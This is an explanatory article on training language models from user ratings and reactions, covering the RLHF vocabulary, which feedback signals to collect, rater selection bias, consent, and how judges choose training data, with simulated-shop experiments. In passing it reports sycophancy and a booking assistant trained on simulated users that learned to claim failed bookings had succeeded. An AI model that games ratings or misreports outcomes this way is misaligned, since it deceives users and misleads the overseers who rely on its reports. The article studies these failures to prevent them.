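# Fine-tuning language models on user ratings without reinforcing their errors

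## What a feedback loop from user ratings is

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. A company that offers such a model to the public also records how people react to its answers, and can use those records to adjust the weights. This creates a feedback loop, because users then react to the updated model's answers, and those reactions can be used to change the model again. A round of the loop runs from collecting reactions to deploying the updated model. Some reactions are explicit feedback, meaning judgments the user gives, such as a thumbs up, a star rating or a choice between two answers. Others are implicit feedback, which has to be inferred from behaviour, such as editing the answer, repeating the request, complaining or keeping code the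 model wrote.

### From a thumbs-down to a changed model

In an invented example, a tenant pastes her lease into a chatbot and asks how much notice she must give. The lease requires two months, but the chatbot answers "two weeks", and she clicks thumbs-down.

Companies handle the click differently, and most publish little about it. Meta, however, described each step for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot it put on a public website in 2022. The paper *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam, or other. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, so the user could type a correction. The system logged all this unless the user had unticked a box that allowed sharing.

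The next step is selection, because a user's click may be wrong. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used the BlenderBot 3 logs to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They had three crowdworkers rate each message in a sample and used the majority rating. The crowdworkers rated as good 89.7% of the messages users had liked and 82.5% of those that drew no reaction. But they also rated as good 53.2% of the messages users had flagged as nonsensical and 38.4% of those flagged as off topic. Penalizing every message with a thumbs-down would therefore have penalized many decent answers.

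If the tenant's click is selected for training, the model trains on her question, the answer and her rating. This adjusts its weights slightly, making "two weeks" less likely after a similar question. One click has little effect, but the effects of thousands of clicks with a common pattern add up.

The company then tests the candidate model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the stages for ChatGPT: automatic tests on fixed sets of questions, trials by staff, safety checks, and finally an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model while the rest keep the old one. The A/B test compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings can therefore be used in both training and testing, and a model that has only become better at earning them will score well in both.

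If the candidate passes, it replaces the old model and the next round starts. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for training that continues as new data arrives after deployment. Despite the name, the model usually doesn't change while people talk to it. Shuster and colleagues, for example, state in a footnote that they train in successive large batches and never update the model online. The tenant who asks again five minutes later, in a fresh conversation, gets a model with the same weights.

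### The training vocabulary

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the terms in this field come from that recipe. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample requests and training makes the model more likely to reproduce those answers token by token. InstructGPT used about 13,000 such requests.

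The rest of the recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers instead of writing them. For each of some 33,000 requests, annotators ranked between four and nine answers, and the rankings trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. It reads a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. Training fits these numbers so that the gap between two answers predicts which one people choose:

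$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two answers' scores differ by 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Once the reward model exists, training can continue for a while without new human ratings. The main model answers requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

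The score is only a stand-in for what people want. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, this makes RLHF prone to over-optimisation, and developers hold the training back with a penalty. They keep a copy of an earlier version, the reference model, and subtract from the reward a charge for moving away from it:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

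Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to request $x$. The average of the log term over the new model's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far its distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. A larger β penalizes this movement more strongly and so keeps the change smaller. Suppose the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time and the new model gives it 4% of the time. The penalty for that answer is β × log 4, or about 1.39β, so a reward advantage of about 0.14 offsets it at β = 0.1, while β = 1 requires an advantage of about 1.39. If the developer trains over many rounds and takes each round's starting model as the new reference, β limits the change in each round but not the total change.

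User ratings do not fit this recipe exactly, because providers generally get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer, with no second answer to the same request to compare it with (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Xu and colleagues handled this by training their reward model to classify each answer as good or bad. Other methods skip the reward model and train directly on the ratings.

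The version of the model that wrote the rated answers also matters. On-policy data are training examples produced by the same version that the developer is updating. Thumbs are on-policy until the next update, after which they may describe mistakes that the model no longer makes. In a small experiment in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) gave two chatbots the same number of user corrections, but retrained one halfway through collection so that the second half addressed its current errors. The retrained chatbot ended 0.4 percentage points more accurate, a modest but statistically significant gain.

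Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation, so many loops train only a small add-on. The usual technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix holds a million numbers, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter for it holds 16,000. Removing the adapter restores the original model. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran a complete loop this way with simulated users. A frozen model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day, and a judge picked the attempts worth learning from. The adapter trained on those attempts overnight, and the model used the new adapter the next morning.

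### Annotators and users

About 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues chose them with a screening test, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, any two of them agreed only about 73% of the time. They were also judging answers to other people's requests, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that an annotator who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted.

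Users know what they wanted, but unlike contractors, they have no rating instructions, and the developer cannot give them any. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, told their contractors to put helpfulness first when rating training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Some users also try to provoke the system. Xu and colleagues classed roughly 30% of BlenderBot 3's conversations as adversarial or toxic, using an automatic filter and a cut-off that they call relatively arbitrary.

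The published numbers make it look easier than it is to tell whether users or crowdworkers give better training data. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and another on about a quarter as many ratings from crowdworkers. The first matched the test labels 80.7% of the time and the second 88.8%. But crowdworkers had also written the test labels, so some of the gap must come from testing the second model against the preferences of the same group that supplied its training data. Training on both sources, after removing users whose ratings looked unreliable, gave 89.2%. Lambert lists as an open question whether preferences collected in a professional setting carry over to the people who later use the model.

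### Weights, memories and prompts

A chatbot can appear to learn without any change to its weights. BlenderBot 3, for example, had a long-term memory stored as text. If a user mentioned that her cat was black, the model wrote a one-line summary and could later add that line to its input. Such a memory takes effect immediately, affects only one user, and disappears when someone deletes the line.

A system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation, also takes effect immediately, but for all users. OpenAI has edited its system prompt as a stopgap during the roughly 24 hours it took to restore an earlier model.

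Training is slower, and it is harder to inspect because the effect of the tenant's thumbs-down isn't stored in any line of text. It also changes answers for people who never rated anything, on subjects that no rating covered. To undo it, the developer must restore an older set of weights or train again.

### Why developers want user data, and how the practice began

Williams and colleagues give three reasons for the interest in user feedback. It costs the provider nothing, it fits the commercial aim of satisfying customers, and it could lead to models that suit individual people. The BlenderBot teams add that conversations with users are more relevant, because users choose their own topics while crowdworkers talk about what researchers ask them to. Some evidence suggests that this matters. When Xu and colleagues trained a small version of their chatbot on existing public dialogue data, the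 share of its replies that their reward model scored as good did not improve (83.3% before, 82.9% after). Training on conversations from the deployment, with labels from a reward model, raised it to 90.4%. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings brought no significant gain without a reward model to extend and clean them.

The idea predates ChatGPT. Hancock and colleagues built a "self-feeding" chatbot, which estimated from each reply whether its partner, a paid crowdworker, was satisfied. If so, the partner's reply became an example to imitate. If not, the bot apologised, asked what it should have said, and trained on predicting the answer. Training on 60,000 examples of each kind raised its accuracy at picking the right reply out of 20 from 30.3% to 39.7% when it had started with little data, and from 44.7% to 46.3% when it had started with a lot. BlenderBot 3 used the approach on the open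 web, where it gathered more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of replies from its successor, BlenderBot 3x, to be good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

Companies first trained commercial assistants on questions from users and ratings from contractors. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on prompts from customers, whom it repeatedly notified that their data might be used for training, but it paid contractors for the ratings. Companies later began to train on users' reactions directly. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days. The maker of the code editor Cursor also runs a feedback loop on its users in production. Outsiders cannot easily tell how common this is. In the September 2026 edition, Lambert still names professional workforces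 as the source of the data behind the most popular models.

### Three ways a loop goes wrong

Some failures begin when a classifier mislabels a user's reaction. People often thank an assistant for its effort and then look elsewhere, and a classifier can mistake the thanks for approval. Kongsilp's first classifier labeled "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with a confidence above 0.9. Such a mistake produces a false accept, which is a failed answer that the system treats as a success and uses as a positive training example. Interpreting reactions more accurately helps only to the extent that users can tell whether the assistant succeeded. On a benchmark where the simulated customer could not see whether the agent had done the job, Kongsilp's classifier interpreted the reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it passed on were failures.

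A loop can also go wrong when every label accurately records what the user felt, because the reward favours pleasing users, which is not always the same as serving them. The best-known result is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, especially by agreeing with a false belief they have expressed. Lambert traces it to tendencies in human raters that annotation guidelines rarely cover, so paid annotation can produce it too. Sycophancy can also worsen without a change of weights. OpenAI reports that stored memories have had this effect in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Rating gaming goes further than sycophancy and means earning good ratings in ways that do not serve the user. Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant on simulated users who could not see that its booking tool had failed. Admitting the error tended to bring bad ratings,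 and after training the assistant told users that the booking had gone through. Cleaning the labels one by one would not catch this problem, since those users really were pleased.

Some errors also compound over rounds of training. A model trained on a wrong answer that the judge accepted produces more answers like it, and the judge may accept some of those too. Hancock and colleagues saw an early form of this when they added a chatbot's own replies to its training examples. After one retraining, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 19.3%, or to 22.7% when they kept only replies that seemed to have satisfied the chatbot's conversation partner. Kongsilp followed models through weeks of nightly updates, and those that judged their own work improved at first and then declined. Across 97 runs of 14 days on a simulated shopping site, models with a larger share of failures among their training examples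 tended to perform worse by the end (a rank correlation of −0.81).

A feedback loop becomes an echo chamber when it returns existing opinions or errors to their source with growing strength and shrinking variety. The narrowing resembles model collapse, in which a model that trains repeatedly on its own output loses rare facts and styles while small mistakes grow. Lambert considers the strongest versions of that worry overstated, because collapse mostly follows from training on unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and fresh human data, varied sources and strong filters largely prevent it. A feedback loop from user ratings has only some of these safeguards, since the rated answers usually come from a single model and the filter is whatever users notice and bother to rate.

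## Choosing which user signals to collect

In the lease example, the tenant knew that "two weeks" was wrong because she had the lease in front of her. Without it, she might have clicked thumbs-up on the same answer. How useful a signal is therefore depends first on whether the user could tell whether the answer was right. People can judge a joke or the tone of an email by reading it, but a thumbs-up on a drug dose or a tax rule mostly shows that the answer sounded plausible.

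Companies may choose signals on grounds other than accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta chose the heart emoji as a signal for training its Meta AI chatbot. Meta wanted a signal that was plentiful, correlated with long-term satisfaction and was easy to read as positive or negative. A signal could meet all three conditions even if users rewarded wrong answers as readily as right ones.

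The other constraint is volume. Users put a heart on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback. Signals in follow-up messages are more common. In the 88,920 conversations that Wang and colleagues drew on, GPT-4 detected dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%. These percentages are of messages, users and conversations respectively, so they are only roughly comparable. The delays in the table are also only order-of-magnitude estimates.

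| Signal | What it measures | How often it arrives | Delay | What biases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Approval of one answer | From 1–3% of users, on the estimate in Wang and colleagues | Seconds to minutes | People with strong opinions click more |
| Heart emoji | Warmth towards a message | On about 0.1% of messages, according to Han and colleagues | Seconds to minutes | Personal conversations and goodbyes draw more hearts |
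| Choice between two answers | Which answer is better | As often as the company asks | Time to read both | Some users come to test models; both answers may be wrong |
| Edit | What the user wanted changed | Only where users work on the text | Minutes to hours | Partial fixes, personal taste |
| Follow-up message | Complaint, correction or praise | In roughly a sixth of conversations, on the labels in Wang and colleagues | Until the next message | Users who give up write nothing; classifiers mistake politeness for praise |
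| Kept or discarded work | Whether the answer was worth using | Wherever the product logs copying or saving | Seconds for a copy, days for code | Many satisfied users have no reason to copy |
| Return visit | Satisfaction with the whole product | At most once per user and period | Days to weeks | Habit, and every other answer the user saw |

### Thumbs, hearts and choices

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is simple to collect, but it doesn't explain why the user gave it. Heart reactions are a narrower signal than they appear. Han and colleagues found that they cluster in conversations where people bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, and that users often leave one to end a conversation warmly. The reward model that Meta built to predict hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and filtering its training data with a safety classifier barely helped.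 Han and colleagues warn that the model's score, used alone, would mainly capture positive tone.

When a company shows a user two answers and asks which is better, both respond to the same request, so a hard request or a bad mood affects them equally. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't control for these factors. But a user who sees two wrong answers can still choose one as better, and the question interrupts whatever the user was doing. The signal also depends on why people are using the model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines two public collections of conversations. The LMSYS logs come from a site where visitors rank answers from two anonymous models, while WildChat records people using GPT models for everyday tasks. The LMSYS conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, so a model trained only on them would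 learn from people who were trying models out.

### Edits, kept work and return visits

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single edit yields several kinds of training data. For example, an assistant might draft "Dear Sir, I write to enquire about the flat", and the user might change it to "Hi Tom, is the flat still free?" The new text is an example to imitate. The two texts together show that the user prefers the second. The amount of change gives a penalty, which is high for a rewrite and zero for a draft the user leaves alone.

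People often stop editing once a text is good enough, so the edited version is probably better than the draft but may still be far from ideal, which makes it a risky example to imitate. "Hi Tom" may also suit this user and hardly anyone else. If the user abandons a draft without editing it, the draft can't be distinguished from a perfect one unless the product also records whether the user sent it. Misra and colleagues tested their methods on simulated users, who are likely to edit more consistently than real ones.

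Copying an answer also signals approval, but *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) explains why not copying it doesn't signal dislike. Someone who asks for the capital of Peru can read the answer and leave satisfied without copying it. Users are also more likely to copy some kinds of answer than others, so a model trained on the raw log might learn to produce code snippets when an explanation would be more useful. The standard remedies for these two problems are hard to combine, because methods that learn from positive and unlabelled examples often assume unbiased data, while methods that remove the bias need explicit labels. Code that a user keeps is stronger evidence if the user has run it, because a crash exposes at least some errors.

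Return visits are close to what a company cares about commercially, but they are weak evidence about any single answer, since a user may even return because yesterday's answer failed. Han and colleagues checked whether new users' reactions on their first day predicted that they would still be active 8 to 14 days later. After controls such as how many messages people had sent that day, a rise of 10 percentage points in the rate at which a user gave hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. People who already like a product may both leave more hearts and come back, so these correlations don't show that better answers made people stay.

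### Star ratings and searches on eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) compared explicit and implicit feedback on eBay, where shoppers could give one to five stars to Spanish translations of English product titles. On a sample of 1,000 titles, the shoppers' ratings had essentially no correlation (−0.05) with those of three bilingual experts. The experts hardly agreed with one another either, with a kappa of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Shoppers may also have rated the product, its picture or their purchase.

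Training directly on star ratings did not help. The model's score on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, was 28.38 before training and 28.19 after. Training on random ratings also gave 28.19. Training only on five-star translations raised the score to 34.35, but training on a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.16. The model apparently benefited from training on product titles, whatever their ratings.

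The implicit signal came from searches. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it, found matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, Kreutzer and colleagues scored its translation by the share of the query words it contained. For the query "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), a title that used "cerradura" for the lock scored 0.5. Training on these scores raised the share of query words in new translations to 68%, from about 63% for the best models without them. BLEU barely changed (34.52, against 34.39 for training on the same translations without the scores), so training on the scores mostly improved the quantity they rewarded. Still, the shoppers knew which words they wanted, whereas to give a star rating they had to judge a translation from a language they might not read.

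### Feedback in chat logs

Follow-up messages could combine the advantages of ratings and behaviour, since users write them for their own purposes and often explain what went wrong. Liu and colleagues read just over 100 conversations from LMSYS and WildChat and labelled every user message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, correcting it, or asking for something it lacked. The second user message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat conversations. Feedback made up more than half of the messages in later turns, and praise was rare.

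These rates probably overstate how common feedback is. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier project whose annotators had already found feedback in them, and users who leave after one answer send no follow-up. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of conversations contain feedback.

The balance between praise and complaint depends on how they are counted. Dissatisfaction was more than twice as common as satisfaction in the data that Wang and colleagues used, but eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a summary of a study by OpenAI, reports more than four positive follow-ups for every negative one by mid-2025. Both counts rely on automated classifiers. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post on the OpenAI study, notes that human annotators barely agreed on the quality of interactions (a kappa of 0.13). The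 ratio of good to bad interactions was 7:1 for self-expression and about 2:1 for multimedia and technical help. One possible reason is that users notice when code fails to run but have no such test for a conversation about feelings.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback in larger samples. On their hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct. Using this detector, they found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In the examples they read, users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Many of the praised LMSYS conversations were attempts to get around the model's safety training. Rewarding every praised answer would also reward the model for complying with such requests.

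#### Does training on complaints help?

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for 20,000 conversations in which the user had complained. For one version they gave it only the original request, and for the other they added the first answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each version, using LMSYS and WildChat separately. This gave four comparisons on each of two benchmarks scored by GPT-4.

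Including the complaint raised the score in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions. Vicuna's score with WildChat data, for example, rose from 6.38 to 6.86. But including the complaint lowered the score in all four comparisons on WildBench, which uses longer and more complex requests from real users. Mistral's score with WildChat data fell from 51.66 to 31.80, and Vicuna ended below the 26.0 it had scored before any training.

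Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at users' unstated wishes, which hurts when a request is already detailed and clear. They also had a reward model compare the two kinds of answer to the LMSYS requests, and the result fits this explanation. Answers that took the complaint into account won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, but only 19% when it was given just the original request.

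Those figures may also mean that automated judges cannot recognise a good correction, as Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026). They had a model plant errors in answers to 500 hard requests, for example by changing a database command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. A second model then revised the answers, with or without simulated user feedback. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of them with feedback and 86.3% without. The much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 77.9% and 42.7%. When the feedback came from real conversations, the rates with and without it were 89% and 70% for Gemini and 53% and 26% for Qwen.

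Don-Yehiya and colleagues then selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and had a stronger model judge which revision was better. For Gemini's revisions, the judge chose the repaired answer in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real feedback. In the rest, it chose the unrepaired answer or a tie. If benchmark judges make the same mistake, their scores will understate the benefit of training on feedback.

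The planted errors support this claim better than the real conversations do. The automated check of whether a revision had worked agreed well with human annotators on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81), but poorly on real feedback (0.24). Even a revision that follows a user's complaint may not be correct. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no model, so they have not shown that better judges would reverse the WildBench result. Their data preparation suggests a different explanation for that result. They kept only complaints that should apply to anyone who asks the same question, and 47.9% passed. The rest included personal preferences, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan after asking only for a pasta recipe. Liu and colleagues did not filter out such complaints, so some of their training examples may have taught the model to apply one person's preferences to everyone.

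Wang and colleagues did raise WildBench scores by training on dissatisfaction, though they used it differently from Liu and colleagues. They had the model they were training write a new answer with the user's complaint in view, then paired it, as the better answer, with the one that had disappointed the user. The best scores rose from 48.7 to 51.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.1 to 58.4 for a 14-billion-parameter one. The two studies also used different models and detected complaints differently, so it isn't clear which change accounts for the gain, but complaints from real users evidently can help on harder requests.

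### Who bothers to rate

Even when users can judge answers well, their feedback is misleading if some of them react more often than others. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers and 90% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate an answer 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied users 2% of the time. The company receives 4,500 thumbs-up from the 900,000 satisfying answers and 2,000 thumbs-down from the other 100,000, so only 69% of the ratings are positive.

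Inverse weighting corrects this by letting each rating stand for all the answers of its kind that drew no rating. If satisfied users rate one answer in 200, each thumbs-up counts as 200 answers. If dissatisfied users rate one in 50, each thumbs-down counts as 50. With $U$ thumbs-up, $D$ thumbs-down, and rating rates $r_+$ and $r_-$ for satisfied and dissatisfied users, the estimated share of satisfying answers is

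$$\hat{q} = \frac{U/r_+}{U/r_+ + D/r_-} = \frac{4{,}500 \times 200}{4{,}500 \times 200 + 2{,}000 \times 50} = 0.9$$

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rating rates. If dissatisfied users were four times as likely to rate as satisfied users, but the company assumed they were twice as likely, it would estimate that 82% of answers satisfied users. If it assumed eight times, it would estimate 95%. The company cannot determine the rates from the ratings alone, because it would receive the same 4,500 and 2,000 clicks if only half the answers satisfied users, with satisfied users rating 0.9% of the time and dissatisfied users 0.4%.

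To learn the rates, the company needs information from people who did not click, for instance by surveying a random sample of users. Because the survey measures satisfaction directly, the weights are useful only for interpreting later ratings, and only while people's rating habits stay the same. Moving the thumbs button could change those habits. Large weights also magnify mistakes, since an accidental thumbs-up with a weight of 200 counts as 200 satisfying answers. Weighting estimates how many users were satisfied, including those satisfied with a wrong answer. It also cannot supply ratings for answers the model never showed anyone.

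Rating habits also differ by subject. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, sort conversations into topics, estimate quality within each topic and weight the estimates by the topic's share of all traffic. This stops a small topic with many complaints from dominating the average. The simplest form of the method, however, assumes that within a topic, people are equally likely to rate good and bad answers, which isn't true in the invented example. More elaborate versions let the two rates differ.

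Morandi and Viswanathan tested several versions on simulated ratings, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Versions without prior information about how often users leave ratings were off by 22 to 33 points, and a version given approximate rates was off by 4 to 13. They claim that a company can get the necessary figures from its own feedback channel, but that looks too optimistic. Such a channel provides counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and in the example above the same counts fit both 90% and 50% satisfaction.

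Morandi and Viswanathan also mention a deployed system in which 34% of ratings were positive, but the corrected estimate was 83%. That estimate comes from an earlier paper on the same method, so it doesn't independently confirm that the correction works.

### Consent and retention

People who click on a heart may not realize that they are sharing more than the heart. Meta's training examples also included the user's request, the answer and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. In the writing assistants that Misra and colleagues describe, the context for an edit can include the rest of the document and calendar information. A company that asks permission to use "your feedback" should therefore specify what it stores with that feedback.

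Implicit feedback needs particular care, because someone who rewrites an email doesn't expect to be training a model. The company has to ask permission beforehand. BlenderBot 3 let users untick a box to keep their conversations from being shared, whereas WildChat offered free access to GPT models in exchange for the logs. Giving users a real choice leaves the developer without data from those who refuse, who may differ from those who agree.

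It is harder to control how long data are kept once they leave the company that collected them. Other researchers derived the dataset behind *DRIFT* from WildChat's public logs, and WildBench takes its questions from the same logs. If a WildChat user later asks for a conversation to be deleted, deleting the original does not delete the copies in these datasets or change models already trained on them. Liu and colleagues list privacy leakage among the risks of training on such dialogues.

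Companies have a reason to keep records of unrated answers too, so that they can correct for who rates, but counts are enough for this correction. A company can sort conversations by topic, store the number of answers and ratings for each topic, and delete the text. However, it then can't re-sort the conversations if the topics turn out to be badly chosen.

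## Deciding which reactions become training data

A company can estimate its users' overall satisfaction from rating counts, but to train the model, the developer has to decide what each reaction implies about a particular answer. The developer can accept the answer as a positive example, which training makes the model more likely to produce. It can reject the answer as a failure, for instance by using it as the worse answer in a pair or by having the model try again. If the reaction leaves open whether the answer was good, the developer can abstain and leave the reaction out of training.

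If the tenant from the lease example responds to "two weeks" with "My lease says two months", the developer should reject the answer. If she writes "Thanks, I'll ask my landlord", she may have believed the chatbot or given up on it, so the developer should abstain. The developer should also abstain if she doesn't reply, because satisfied users may do nothing, a point that *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* makes about copying.

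Accepting a bad answer as training data can do more harm than leaving out a good one, because the error can compound over later rounds, while the omission wastes only one example.

### Four possible judges

Nobody can read every reaction, so a rule or a model, which Kongsilp calls the judge, selects the ones to use as training data. The most reliable judge checks the outcome, for example by running code against tests or looking up whether a booking exists. No such check is available for much of what people ask chatbots, including questions about leases.

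A judge can also take users' explicit feedback at face value and accept an answer after a thumbs-up or a "perfect". This requires no interpretation, but few users give explicit feedback, and some who do so praise answers they cannot check.

Another option is to have the model grade its own answers. This grades every answer at little cost, but a model tends to overlook the same errors when grading as when answering. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare repaired and unrepaired answers from a smaller model. Gemini picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error on its own, but 72.2% when it needed the user's feedback to fix it.

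Finally, a separate model can classify users' reactions. If the developer freezes this classifier's weights while training the main model, errors that the main model picks up cannot spread to the classifier, but the classifier also keeps its own errors.

### Nightly training in a simulated shop

Kongsilp compared all four in the same loop, over 127 runs lasting up to a year. Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters read a request, searched among 1,000 products and had 15 steps to buy something. WebShop scores each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request, and Kongsilp counted 0.5 or more as a success. Each night, Kongsilp trained the model on the attempts that the judge had accepted, called lessons, and on recent lessons from earlier nights. The model was then tested on 50 separate tasks and scored from 0 to 100.

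The table shows average exam scores on day 14. Each row covers five runs, except one that covers four because a self-judging run crashed. The plain user reacted to each outcome with one fixed kind of sentence or stayed silent, while the realistic user could also give up politely, reply vaguely or move on to the next request without comment.

| Judge | Simulated user | Day-14 score | Standard deviation across runs |
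|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| Stated verdict, interpreted without error | Plain | 41.6 | 23.1 |
| The model itself | Plain | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| The model itself, shown the user's words | Plain | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| None (no training) | Plain | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Frozen classifier, first version | Plain | 39.7 | 21.3 |
| Frozen classifier, second version | Realistic | 22.5 | 30.8 |
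| Frozen classifier, third version | Realistic | 45.1 | 25.3 |

The scores mostly measure whether the model presses "Buy Now". Before training, it bought something on only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training with the true outcome as judge, it bought something on 99% of them, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, the model had stopped pressing the button.

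Learning this took very few examples. The five stated-verdict runs had zero to seven lessons each, and none of them was a lesson from a failure. Three runs still reached 54 to 61, while the other two stayed between 14 and 19.

Models that judged their own work learned quickly and then declined. By day 7 they averaged 55, or 45 if they also saw the user's words. By day 14 all nine runs had fallen, one of them to 0, and with so few runs Kongsilp could not show that self-judging was better than no training (p = 0.12). To find out whether the models would recover, Kongsilp ran a year-long test of the version that saw the user's words. The average of its five runs peaked at 52 around day 6. It was 15 on day 14, no higher than before training, and 5 after a year, when three of the runs were at 0. A single run judged by the true outcome ended the year at 61. Kongsilp tried four adapter designs,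 some meant to protect earlier learning, but none stopped the decline.

Some of the gap between the true outcome and the other judges may come from extra training. When any judge other than the true outcome rejected an attempt, the model got a second try with a hint, and a successful second try became a training example.

### Polite customers who gave up

The first frozen classifier worked adequately for the plain user, though its lead over self-judging in the same experiment (39.7 against 16.1) could be chance (p = 0.07). For the realistic user, Kongsilp built a second version from about 48,000 reactions labelled by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. This version abstained whenever its confidence was below 0.65. Kongsilp chose that threshold because it was the lowest at which the classifier accepted at most 3% of the reactions that Qwen3-32B had labelled as rejections.

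Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night. In one case, a shopper asked for loafers in size 6.5, the model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The classifier gave this reaction the top score with a confidence of 0.92. Each of the three runs trained on one to three conversations that night in which the model gave up like this. They scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

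The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, which ruled out thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging and silence. If it was, the version then checked whether the user approved. Each check had its own confidence threshold. Kongsilp tested the second and third versions on the same recorded reactions. The second mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, and the third mistook 1.0%. However, the third recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for the second. The test somewhat overstates the third version's accuracy, because its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers customer's farewell.

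Four of the five runs with this classifier were at 53–60 on day 14. The fifth had learned from a single give-up on the first night and fell to 0. Kongsilp then extended the runs to 60 days, and the four good ones fell to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60. By then the classifier was no better than self-judging, even though only 2–10% of the lessons in these four runs were failures.

Kongsilp doesn't know why the gains faded. A shortage of lessons may have been the cause, since the classifier accepted only 10–13% of the successful attempts. This left about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when lessons were selected by the true outcome. But the runs with the first classifier had even fewer lessons, and most of them kept their gains until they ended on day 14. Kongsilp has not done a run that uses the true outcome but has only two lessons a day, which would show whether the shortage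 was the cause.

### Customers who could not see the result

WebShop's simulated users knew what the model had bought, but in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the customer never sees the database where the model changes flight bookings, shop orders or phone plans. Kongsilp ran models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters for 30 days, three times with each judge. The training tasks covered airlines and retail, and the test also included telecom tasks, which were not used in training.

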